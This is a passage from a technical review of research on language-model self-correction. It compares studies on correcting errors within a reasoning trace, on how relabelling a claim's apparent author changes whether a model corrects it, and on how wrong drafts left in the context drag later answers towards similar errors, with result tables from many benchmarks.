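| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2 | 98.4 | 85.8 | 86.2 |

On these figures, Qwen3-8B removed two thirds of its errors on MATH-500 and a tenth or less on AIME. The MATH-500 figure is probably too high. If the extractor mistakes an intermediate result for a candidate answer, a trace with no errors can be counted as one that corrected itself, and a 6% extraction error rate matters when only 8% of first candidates are wrong. When Kang and colleagues made Qwen3-8B stop at its first candidate, its MATH-500 score fell by 3.0 points, compared with the 5.2 implied by the table. The later reasoning therefore did correct some errors, though perhaps fewer than the table indicates.

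Kang and colleagues also conclude that models reflect more on easier problems, based on how often a model restates or changes its answer. Qwen3-8B stated an average of 6.9 candidate answers per trace on MATH-500 and 3.7 on the harder AIME 2025, and five of the other seven models followed the same pattern. But all eight models wrote more tokens after the first candidate on AIME than on MATH-500.

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared the first complete solution in a trace with later ones, using five models on AIME 2025 and a set of graduate-level science questions. The published shares imply that only 1–8% of wrong first solutions were replaced by right ones. Later solutions also turned right answers wrong more often than they corrected wrong ones, which conflicts with the net gains that Kang and colleagues measured. The researchers may have scored the alternative solutions rather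 than the model's final answer, in which case a wrong alternative would count as harm even if the model later discarded it.

### Corrections that leave the error in place

Jiang and colleagues also inserted messages into Qwen3-8B's traces to signal that it had made an error early on. While the model was still writing its first solution, it corrected the error 67% of the time. Another 32% of the time it made a "fake correction", changing the wording but continuing with the same faulty logic. Once it had moved on to later solutions, 64% of its responses were fake corrections, 31% were refusals to correct, and only about 5% were real corrections. So an announced correction in a trace is poor evidence that the model has dropped the error, especially late in the trace.

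Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, found that without further prompting, most of the checks models made after an answer were shallow and didn't involve looking for the cause of a possible mistake or trying another strategy. Prompting for fuller reflection fixed 43 of 62 cases in which self-correction had failed. Because the experiment tested only known failures, it doesn't show how many right answers the same prompt would make wrong.

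In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces, mostly from small models they had trained themselves, and found real changes of strategy in only about 6%. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 14% of the traces with a change and 33% of those without. Differences in problem difficulty explain part of this gap, which shrank from 18 points to about 8 when they compared traces on the same problem.

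Prompting the same model to reconsider its answers in a second pass raised its mathematics accuracy from 32.2% to 40.6%. Based on the published counts, its correction and corruption rates were both about 23%. When the two rates are equal, the break-even rule predicts a gain only if the model's initial accuracy is below 50%, as it was here.

### Repeating the same kind of failure

In *Illusions of reflection*, Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025) asked eight models to supply new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' task had strict rules but many acceptable answers, unlike mathematics problems, where a correction is easy to recognise because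 there is one right answer.

In half the sessions the models invented four questions, and in the other half they looked for existing trick questions that were not already in the test. Three AI graders marked each question, and it was rejected if any of them failed it. The model then explained why its rejected questions had failed, wrote itself advice and tried again with that advice in the prompt. This is more help than a model gets inside a trace, because the graders had already identified the failures.

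The average pass rate rose from 23.0% to 44.1%. It could not have fallen, since the models replaced only rejected questions. The gain was larger for finding questions (28.9% to 60.2%) than for inventing them (17.2% to 28.1%). Simply retrying worked about as well as retrying with self-written keywords or instructions, which suggests that much of the gain came from the extra attempt.

In 85.4% of cases where a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first. A few kinds of failure were so common that 74.7% would have matched even if the second failures had been drawn at random from the same mix. The excess of about 11 points is better evidence than the 85.4% figure that the models carried particular errors over from the first attempt, although the graders agreed only moderately with human markers.

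In one session, o4-mini proposed a well-known puzzle about lily pads and stated that it was not part of the test, although it is. After the rejection, the model defended the choice and submitted the puzzle again. Weatherhead and colleagues note that models can list the test's original questions when asked, so this looks like a failure to use information the model already had. The five reasoning models in the experiment, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, gained about 22 points on average, the same as the other three models.

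### Recovering from a bad opening

Another way to measure commitment is to start a model on a faulty line of reasoning and let it continue. The results depend heavily on where the fault comes from.

Reasoning models can recover well from simple planted errors. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) let each model write the first 100 tokens of a solution, then had another model insert an error, such as a misplaced decimal point. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 96.4% to 89.3% on grade-school problems and from 91.9% to 90.0% on MATH-500. Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, fell from 96.4% to 43.1% on the grade-school problems and from 75.0% to 52.2% on MATH-500.

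von Recum and colleagues planted wrong steps and invented facts in the correct traces of nine reasoning models. In most cases the models still reached the right answer in a majority of eight continuations. Early errors did more damage, and larger models recovered better. Expressions of doubt seem to help, because accuracy fell when a paraphrase removed them while keeping the content. Recovery was sometimes expensive, with traces growing to more than three times their normal length. This test used only problems that all nine models had already solved, so the models had the ability to replace the planted error with the truth.

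Models do worse when they continue from their own mistakes. *Learning from Peers in Reasoning Models* (2025) took ten wrong responses from each of several models, on questions that the model sometimes got right. When the models continued from the first 15% of a wrong response, accuracy was nearly 20 points lower than when they started from the question alone.

Models also have trouble abandoning a finished argument for a wrong answer. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took a model's correct explanation, removed the sentences that announced the answer and placed the rest at the start of a new trace. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B then reached the right answer 94.8% of the time. When they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the explanation, accuracy fell to 28.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%. Incomplete wrong openings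 did less harm. On 53 competition problems, they lowered most models' scores by 3.7 to 11.4 points, or roughly two to six problems, and did not lower the score of the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B.

Adding a cue to reconsider helps only partly. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted complete wrong solutions from a small model into the reasoning traces of larger ones. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after these solutions raised the larger models' accuracy considerably, but it stayed well below what they achieved from scratch.

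The most direct comparison between continuing and starting again comes from Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought*. They collected 484 failed traces from four models and found that 89% contained an early wrong commitment, such as an unjustified assumption, that later checking did not undo. This percentage doesn't show how often models escape such errors, because the sample excluded traces that recovered. They also cut traces at different points and let the models continue. For gpt-oss-20b, 17.5% of continuations were right when the cut removed the wrong commitment, compared with 6.7% when the cut came later, at an attempt to check the commitment, and left it in place. Removing the error made success more than twice as likely, but over four fifths of the new attempts still failed, so the commitment was only part of the problem. Many of these questions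 may have been too hard for the model.

*Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) cut failed Qwen3-4B traces on AIME 2026 problems at ten points. In the traces shown, continuations from early cuts often succeeded, but success dropped sharply at later cuts and stayed low. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026), models rewrote the last quarter of their traces. When the earlier reasoning was flawed, they typically continued along similar lines, sometimes to a different wrong answer.

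Nearly all these experiments used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Liao and colleagues explain that companies selling access to closed models generally don't let researchers insert text into a trace. Even the 2026 papers tested models released in 2025 or earlier. Larger models usually recovered better from errors, so the results may understate what the strongest models of late 2026 can do. But Yang and colleagues found that larger models were more easily drawn into a short, irrelevant line of thought than smaller ones.

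### Preventing the commitment

Longer reasoning helps more before the first candidate answer than after it. The snowball experiments had already suggested this, and reasoning models write much more before answering than the models in those experiments did, particularly on hard problems. Qwen3-8B wrote about 2,500 tokens before its first candidate on MATH-500 and about 12,300 on AIME 2025.

Training results also suggest that most of the benefit comes from better first candidates. Kang and colleagues compared two models before and after reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind most reasoning models. First-candidate accuracy rose by 7.7 points in one model and 4.6 in the other, while the contribution from later reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. They also varied the share of training traces that contained a successful correction. Even when every trace contained one,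 the models became no more likely to correct a wrong candidate.

A model can adopt a false assumption long before it names an answer, so postponing the answer does not prevent every wrong commitment. In the failures that Chen, Yu and colleagues studied, 44% of the wrong commitments came in the first fifth of the reasoning trace. They trained a small model to predict where a trace had gone wrong, and used it to restart the reasoning from just before that point. On five sets of hard problems, this raised the average accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model from 64.5% to 69.1%. For gpt-oss-120b, the strongest model they tested, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 79.2%. They attribute the drop partly to the predictor misplacing errors and partly to restarts disrupting reasoning that was nearly right.

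## Making the model read its own claim as someone else's

In the snowball experiments, GPT-4 rejected most of its false supporting claims when shown them in a new session. But a new session removes the original question, the answer and the reasons, and it also makes the claim come from the user instead of the model. If the change of author is the main reason for these rejections, software might get a model to drop a false claim within the same conversation by presenting it as someone else's. To test this, researchers have kept a claim's wording fixed and changed or hidden only its apparent source.

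### The same error under two labels

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) inserts the same error either into the model's own turn, which the model then continues, or into the user's message, which the model answers in a new turn. In one item, the question is 1 + 1 and the inserted error is "The answer is 3." In Tsui's illustration, the model ends its turn without correcting the error when the sentence is in its own turn, but replies that the answer is 2 when the sentence is in the user's message.

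The benchmark has 286 trivial questions of this kind, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a mistake that GPT-4.1 inserted into the worked solution, and 448 harder problems with faulty solutions that a language model really produced. A correction counts only if the model reaches the right final answer. Tsui then computes what he calls the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

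If a model corrects 80% of errors that appear to be the user's and 28% of errors that appear to be its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. A model that corrects both equally often has a blind spot of zero. Dividing by the accuracy on the user's apparent errors adjusts for errors the model can't correct no matter who seems to have made them. But the result doesn't show how often the model corrects errors overall, so a model that corrects 8% and 2.8% also has a blind spot of 65%.

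Over 14 open models, none of them reasoning models, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The average accuracies behind it, with the effect of adding the word "Wait" after the error, were:

| Right final answers (%) | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
| School mathematics | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

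The models varied widely in how often they corrected errors in their own turns. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of these errors, while Qwen3-14B with its reasoning mode off corrected 0.4%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of two closed models that Tsui also tested, corrected 99.7% of the trivial errors in the user's message but only 42.7% of those in its own turn. Missing knowledge can't explain this gap, because the model corrected nearly all the errors when they appeared in the user's message.

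The two conditions differ in more than authorship. The model can stop when the error is in its own turn, because it has already finished its answer, but it has to write a reply when the error is in the user's message. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the role label from the position in the chat, and therefore limits the claim to "conversational role."

### "Wait"

Adding "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without retraining the model or changing the label. "But" and "However" helped less, raising accuracy on school mathematics to about 61% and 60%. Part of the explanation may be that the model can no longer end its turn on the wrong answer once the software has added the word, and that "wait" usually introduces a second thought in ordinary writing.

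Every item in the benchmark contains an error, so adding "Wait" is always appropriate there. In ordinary use, the software would have to add it after right answers too, and Tsui's experiment gives no corruption rate for them. We therefore can't use the break-even rule to determine whether the word would raise or lower a model's overall accuracy. The results for "Are you sure?", which also expresses doubt without adding information, are a reason for caution. The method also requires permission to write into the model's turn, which most companies that sell access to closed models don't give.

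Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to turn a text predictor into a chatbot. In five common collections of such examples, the median example contained no words that typically introduce corrections, such as "wait", "but" or "hmm", and 95% of examples contained at most one. In two collections of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170 such words, partly because traces are much longer than ordinary answers. A training experiment gives better evidence. After training on 5,306 reasoning traces, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 36.3% of the errors in its own turn on school mathematics, up from 1.9%. Most of those traces had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model had probably learned to correct itself rather than learned new mathematics. Models that their developers had trained for reasoning showed little or no blind spot, which also fits Tsui's explanation.

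Tsui also looked for the label's effect inside two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. He recorded each model's internal activity at the last token of an error under both labels and averaged the difference. He then subtracted that difference while the model was processing an error in its own turn, which should shift the activity toward what it would be if the user had written the error. On school mathematics, subtracting a moderate amount raised Llama's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8% and Qwen's from 19.0% to 31.4%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

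A stronger push raised the two models' correction rates to 31.4% and 60.8%, still well below the 65.2% and 89.5% they reached when the error was in the user's message. At this strength, Llama sometimes wrote the marker that opens a new assistant turn before correcting the error, as if the text before it were a message to answer. The models' internal activity therefore carries something like a role label, and changing it makes corrections more likely. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so the word must work some other way.

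### The models' own errors

The models had not made any of the errors discussed so far, even those that Tsui placed in the model's turn. He also tested three models with seven to eight billion parameters on errors they had made themselves. He used wrong answers that each model had produced and left uncorrected, taken from two existing collections. He put these answers in the user's message, as before, and counted how often the model now reached the right answer.

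| Model | Source of its errors | Errors tested | Corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | ProcessBench, mathematics | 198 | 6.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProcessBench, mathematics | 172 | 6.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ProcessBench, mathematics | 274 | 9.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RewardBench 2, facts | 76 | 5.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, facts | 130 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RewardBench 2, mathematics | 138 | 4.3 |

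Changing the label left between 89% and 96% of the models' own errors uncorrected. The contrast was sharpest for Qwen2.5-7B. When the error was in the user's message, it corrected 89.5% of the planted mistakes in school mathematics and 57.6% of another model's real mistakes, but only 6.4% of its own. ProcessBench includes olympiad problems far beyond a model of this size, but even without the two hardest sets of problems, Qwen corrected only 12.5% of its own errors.

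Tsui treats the 4.3–10.8% as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch. The models may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, or they may have had it but not used it even under the new label. The test cannot distinguish these cases. The figures may also overstate the label's effect, because Tsui does not compare them with the results of having the models answer the same questions again from scratch. They also don't show how often the models replaced an uncorrected error with a new one.

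The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because Tsui chose errors that the models had left uncorrected. Accuracy in the model's own turn is therefore zero, and the formula would give 100% however few errors the new label fixed. The 64.5% average is a sound measure of how much the label matters for errors that a model can fix fairly easily, but, as Tsui notes, it does not estimate how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. The second table is more relevant to a user whose chatbot has just made a mistake, though nobody has repeated that test on a large model.

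### An answer shown, hidden or credited to another model

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied answers that models had chosen themselves. They asked Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, 2,000 questions about which of two latitudes was correct for a given city. It answered about three quarters of them correctly. They then asked it to choose again. In some runs it could still see its first answer, and in others they had replaced that answer with "xx".

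The second prompt also described a fictional adviser model's answer and its accuracy, which ranged from 50% to 100%. The adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, contradicted it, or was blank.

Gemma changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the advice was blank, it never changed a visible answer. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after people's tendency to think better of an option because they chose it. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

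| Changed the first answer (%) | Answer shown | Answer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, all advice | 13.1 | 32.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B, contrary advice | 39.2 | 85.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B, answer credited to another model | 33.2 | 31.3 |
| GPT-4o, blank advice | 0.7 | 35.2 |
| GPT-4o, contrary advice | 83.8 | 87.9 |
| o1-preview, all advice | 18.1 | 42.6 |

These rates count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right, so they measure how committed a model is to its answer rather than how well it corrects mistakes. A model that can't see its first answer is answering again rather than reconsidering, and some answers will differ because of random sampling and small changes in the prompt. Hiding the first answer also makes the model more likely to abandon true claims, although Gemma was more likely to change answers in which it had little confidence.

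Kumaran and colleagues ruled out two simple explanations. The first was that the model copies the visible answer without looking at the question again. They asked Gemma which of two numbers was even, which it always got right, and replaced its answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the planted answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its real answers. The second was that the model favours anything written in the context over facts it has to recall from its weights. When they invented cities and listed all the latitudes in the prompt, the bias was about as large as before, at 17.2% against 33.2%.

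They then told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed 33.2% of the visible answers and 31.3% of the hidden ones, a difference well within chance. They conclude that the model sticks to an answer only when it is the model's own. This is the most direct evidence in any of the experiments that authorship causes the bias. But the new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which Gemma had not been told about its own answers, so the effect of authorship can't be separated from the effect of that warning.

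A related experiment suggests that models are more confident in an answer labelled as their own, even when they didn't choose it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) put each of the four options in a multiple-choice question either in the model's turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely that option was to be correct. Six open models were on average 16 to 27 points more confident in an option when it was in their own turn than when it was in the user's message, depending on how they were asked for their confidence. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points.

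Only one of the four options can be right, so the four confidence figures should add up to 100%. They added up to between 198% and 315% when the answer was in the model's turn, and to between 135% and 243% when it was in the user's message. Moving the answer to the user's message therefore reduces overconfidence but doesn't eliminate it. The extra confidence went to right and wrong options alike, so moving the answer also lowers a model's confidence in its right answers.

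### Too much weight on contradiction

Kumaran and colleagues found a second bias, which pulls in the opposite direction. They compared Gemma's changes in confidence with Bayes' rule, which gives the correct update for someone who takes the adviser's stated accuracy at face value. If a model is 80% sure of answer B and an adviser with 70% accuracy says A, its confidence in B should become

(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

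a fall of 17 points. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's confidence moved 2.58 times as far as the rule prescribes, on average. At that ratio, the fall in this example would be about 43 points, leaving the model at 37% and ready to switch. Advice that agreed with Gemma moved its confidence only 1.1 times as far as it should have. With the first answer visible, and after allowing for the boost that visibility gives, Gemma still gave contrary advice twice its proper weight.

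Advice that is 50% accurate is worthless in a choice between two options. Yet Gemma switched more often than not when such advice contradicted a hidden answer and its confidence in that answer had been below 77%. GPT-4o showed both biases in an extreme form. It almost never changed a visible answer without advice, but it abandoned 84% of its visible answers when advice contradicted them.

This helps to explain how the same chatbot can seem both stubborn and easily swayed in one conversation. It also complicates the case for relabelling, because crediting a claim to someone else removes the model's bias towards its own answers, but any hint that another party disagrees introduces its bias towards giving in. The adviser in this experiment was fictitious and the experimental design determined its answers, so a model that yielded to them had learned nothing about the city.

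### Copying a claim out of the model's reasoning

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested relabelling in agents, which are models that work through a task in steps and record their reasoning in "thought" blocks. They inserted a thought with a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a correct piece of reasoning. They let the model continue for two turns and kept only the tasks in which it had not pointed out the error. Then they asked it to audit its reasoning and identify any wrong intermediate result before giving a final answer.

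In the baseline condition, the model received only this instruction. In the other conditions, it first received an exact copy of the false claim in a user's message, in the output of a calculator tool, or in a block of the system's text marked as memory. The original stayed in the thought block. A correction counted only if the model explicitly named the claim and rejected it.

| Model and task | Named the error, audit only (%) | Copy from user (points) | Copy from tool (points) | Copy in memory (points) |
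|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 16.7 | +26.7 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, mathematics | 0.0 | +60.0 | +3.3 | +86.7 |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 40.0 | +50.0 | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, mathematics | 53.3 | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, mathematics | 66.7 | +6.7 | 0.0 | +23.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B, mathematics | 30.0 | +66.7 | – | +66.7 |
| Phi-4-14B, mathematics | 20.0 | +73.3 | +73.3 | +80.0 |
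| gpt-oss-20B (reasoning), mathematics | 76.7 | +16.7 | +3.3 | +16.7 |
| Qwen3-30B (reasoning), mathematics | 53.3 | −3.3 | 0.0 | +30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | +80.0 | +56.7 | +63.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, ordering puzzles | 0.0 | +93.3 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple-choice logic | 66.7 | +6.7 | +16.7 | +13.3 |

Each row covers 30 tasks, so a single task accounts for 3.3 points. The large gains are far too big to be due to chance. None of the gains for gpt-oss-20B or for multiple-choice logic is statistically significant, and the one for Gemini is not significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Labelling the claim as memory usually worked best for mathematics, while labelling it as a user's message usually worked best for the ordering puzzles.

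Reasoning models had less to gain. With the audit instruction alone, gpt-oss-20B named the error in 77% of tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in all of its 57 trials, however the claim was labeled. Qwen3-30B named it only about half the time, but putting a copy of the claim in the user's message or the tool's output didn't help. Kumaran and colleagues found a choice-supportive bias in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so training a model to reason doesn't reliably remove its bias toward its own claims.

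When the model's claim was copied into a user's message, putting "Wait" in front of it did not increase the effect. Chen, Su and colleagues infer that the change of role causes the effect and that the word is incidental. Their experiment doesn't quite support this, because the role had already changed when they added the word. When Tsui put "Wait" in the model's own turn, it had a substantial effect.

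The gains in the table concern only what the model admits. For two of the models, Chen, Su and colleagues also checked the final answers on the mathematics problems:

| Mathematics (%) | Qwen2.5-72B, named the error | Qwen2.5-72B, right final answer | Llama-3.3-70B, named the error | Llama-3.3-70B, right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit only | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
| Copy from user | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
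| Copy from tool | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Copy in memory | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

None of the changes in final answers was statistically reliable. With the audit instruction alone, both models already got most problems right but hardly ever mentioned the false claim, because they worked out the correct value without comment. Relabelling led them to make many of these corrections openly. Llama's results show that a model can reject the claim more often without getting more answers right. With the copy in memory, it rejected the claim in 26 of 30 tasks but finished with only 17 right answers, four fewer than with no copy. With the copy in the tool's output, it rejected the claim once and finished with 26 right answers. Chen, Su and colleagues suggest that a model that openly commits to a replacement value sometimes commits to a wrong one, although a difference of four tasks is too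 small to establish this.

An open correction still has some value because the user learns that an earlier statement was false, and the next program to read the agent's output has a record of it. Relabeling a claim requires someone to know which claim to copy, and models are poor at finding their own errors. Every claim in the experiment was false, so the results don't show how often a model would reject its own true claim under a new label.

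### How much is authorship?

Chen, Su and colleagues ran controls on Qwen2.5-72B that help separate the effect of authorship from that of position. Repeating the claim inside a thought block, as late in the context as the copy in memory, raised the rate of naming the error from 16.7% to only 23.3%, so repetition and recency explain little. Setting the claim apart with brackets, the word "NOTE" or a meaningless tag, without assigning it to anyone, raised the rate to between 33% and 40%. Putting the claim in a memory block raised it to 70%. So a little under half of the gain came from making the claim a separate object that the model could respond to, and the rest came from the description of its source.

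That description seems to depend more on words than on the chat format's role label. When the claim stayed in the system's text but its tag changed from "memory" to a nonsense string, the rate fell to 30%, no better than brackets. With the tag "retrieved", it was 63%. These comparisons involve one model and 30 problems, but a newer experiment on a different question suggests the same thing.

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, tried to make Qwen3.5-27B give up right answers to multiple-choice questions by adding notes that named a wrong option. Moving a note from the end of the system message to the top of the user's message changed its role label but not its position relative to the question, and shifted the error rate by only a few points. Moving it within the user's message, from before the question to after the options, had a larger effect. This raised the error rate by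 about 8 points for a bare note but lowered it by about 27 points for a note with a false argument. Attributing a bare note to the session's organiser instead of another participant raised the error rate by about 11 points.

Ni also tested authorship directly, and the result conflicts with that of Kumaran and colleagues. The model first answered a question with a short explanation. Ni then replayed this text before the misleading note, either as the model's own previous turn or as another participant's solution. Under both labels, the replay made the model less likely to abandon a right answer. It removed most of the effect of a note that gave no argument and about half the effect of a note with a false argument.

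Gemma saw only a single-letter answer, with no reason to believe it except who wrote it. Qwen saw a worked explanation, which can persuade a model regardless of its author. If that difference explains the results, relabelling will work best on short claims given without reasoning, and worst on the long, reasoned errors that modern models tend to produce. Nobody has tested this prediction on a model's own false claims.

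The use of planted errors limits the case for relabelling more than the doubts about authorship do. Tsui and, separately, Chen, Su and colleagues measured large effects using errors that somebody else wrote, often on problems the models could solve. In another test by Chen, Su and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B adopted a planted false claim 83% of the time when it appeared in the model's own thoughts, and at most 3% of the time when it appeared only under an outside role. This is hard to reconcile with their main experiment, in which Qwen mostly reached the right answer despite the false claim in its thoughts, though the tasks and prompts differed. The model's resistance to outside claims was also fragile, because a single instruction to treat the memory as true raised adoption from 3% to 70%.

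Kumaran and colleagues did use the model's real answers, but they counted changed answers without reporting how many of the changes were corrections. Of these experiments, only Tsui's test on three small models measured how often a new label alone corrects a model's own errors, and the rate was about one in ten at best.

Ni also examined real errors, but gave the model a note that simply named the right option. Qwen3.5-27B then answered correctly in 80% of the cases it had first got wrong when its earlier answer was not shown, but in only 23% when its wrong answer and reasoning appeared before the note. The model would have answered some of the 80% correctly on a second attempt even without the note, since Ni chose questions that it got right only some of the time.

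## Telling the model its draft is wrong while the draft stays in view

Ni's result suggests that flagging a mistake may help less than one would hope while the mistake stays in the conversation. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in reasoning models. The title is their term for the tendency of a wrong attempt in the context to pull new attempts towards similar errors.

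### The cost of a wrong draft

They tested eleven models on eight tasks. Four were sets of problems from the 2024 and 2025 editions of two student mathematics competitions, AIME and HMMT. The others were GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Redux (general knowledge), CRUXEval-I (reasoning about code) and the number puzzle Game of 24. Because of the cost, they tested GPT-5 and two Gemini models only on the competition problems. The other eight models were open-weight.

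Cheng and colleagues took drafts from the three best open models on each task. To exclude problems that were too easy or too hard, they kept a problem only if these three models had given at least two right and two wrong answers to it. That left 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 569 of the 2,629 questions in MMLU-Redux. Each model answered each problem 16 times with no draft, with one wrong draft and with two. When they included a draft, they prompted the model to check it step by step, give a verdict of "correct" or "incorrect", and then write a full solution, reusing any sound ideas.

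Because every draft was wrong, the model's accuracy with one draft in view is its correction rate. Its accuracy with no draft is its clean-slate accuracy, and the difference between the two is how much the draft lowers accuracy.

| Right answers (%) | AIME 2024, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts | AIME 2025, no draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
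| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 86.3 | 87.5 | 81.7 | 82.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 55.3 | 40.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9 | 17.5 | 21.3 | 51.9 | 18.8 | 20.7 |
| Nemotron-32B | 83.8 | 67.5 | 63.1 | 78.4 | 61.5 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0 | 41.3 | 30.0 | 54.8 | 31.3 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 55.6 | 30.6 | 20.6 | 45.7 | 20.2 | 11.1 |

GPT-5 lost 12 answers out of 208 on AIME 2025 and almost none on AIME 2024. The small open model gpt-oss-20b lost about two thirds of its right answers on both sets. The Gemini models seem to have lost little, but their published scores match each other in six of twelve conditions, which looks like a copying error.

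A few models did no worse with wrong drafts, mostly on HMMT 2024. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 21.9% with no draft to 22.3% with one and 27.0% with two, while GPT-5's stayed at about 77%. The drafts for that set came from models stronger than Qwen3-8B, so they may have contained ideas it would not have found by itself.

GPT-5's resilience may be partly due to the prompt, which told it to look for errors. In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) put wrong answers into conversations without telling the models to check them, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's earlier reply. In tests of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, performance fell by 38% on spatial mathematics problems and 40% on coding problems. Across their experiments, performance fell by at least a further 14% as repetitions of the same mistake increased from one to five.

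For gpt-oss-20b, though, the instruction to check caused much of the harm. When Cheng and colleagues removed it and left the draft in place, the model's score rose from 17.5% to 41.3% on AIME 2024 and from 18.8% to 46.6% on AIME 2025. The wrong text alone therefore lowers this model's mathematics scores far less than the drop shown in the table. The same change recovered only about a third of its loss on the science questions and none of its loss on Game of 24. It also lowered Nemotron-32B's score on the science questions by ten points.

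These experiments measure the effect of having wrong text in view, but they cannot show whether it matters that the model wrote that text. GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b wrote none of the drafts, and the drafts appeared in the user's message with no indication that the model had written them. Presenting a claim as someone else's would not have removed the effect, because the prompt already presented the drafts that way.

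### What the new answers keep

Game of 24 lets researchers measure how closely a new answer resembles the draft. The player gets four whole numbers from 1 to 13 and must make 24 by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, using each number exactly once. Any attempt can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the tips and the operations at the branching points. Two attempts can then be compared by tree edit distance, which is the smallest number of node deletions, insertions and replacements that turns one tree into the other (Paaßen, 2018, *Revisiting the tree edit distance and its backtracing*).

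Suppose the numbers are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the draft is (1 × 2 + 3) × 4, which makes 20. Replacing the first multiplication sign with a plus gives (1 + 2 + 3) × 4 = 24, at a distance of 1 from the draft. Another solution, (1 + 3) × (2 + 4), is at a distance of 4. The four edits are deleting the inner multiplication, deleting the 2, inserting a new addition and inserting the 2 under it. Both solutions are correct, but only the first keeps the draft's structure.

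Models that had seen a wrong draft wrote answers that were closer to it, on average, than the answers they wrote to the same problems without seeing a draft. The difference remained when Cheng and colleagues stopped telling the models they could reuse sound ideas, and when they showed the models two drafts and measured the distance to the nearer one.

A short distance does not make an answer wrong, as the example shows. The average also includes answers in which the model accepted the draft and repeated it. But the pattern generally held even when the model had rejected the draft, so these models were still building on work they had just judged wrong.

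With no draft, gpt-oss-20b reached a right answer to the puzzle in 78.3% of its attempts, compared with 41.6% when a wrong draft was in view. Without that baseline, the 41.6% could look like successful self-correction.

### Labelling the draft as wrong

A wrong draft might mislead a model only because the model fails to notice that the draft is wrong. To test this, Cheng and colleagues rewrote the prompt to state repeatedly, in capitals, that the draft's final answer was incorrect and to tell the model not to copy it.

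| Right answers (%) | No draft | Wrong draft, told to check it | Wrong draft, labelled incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2024 | 66.3 | 43.8 | 25.0 |
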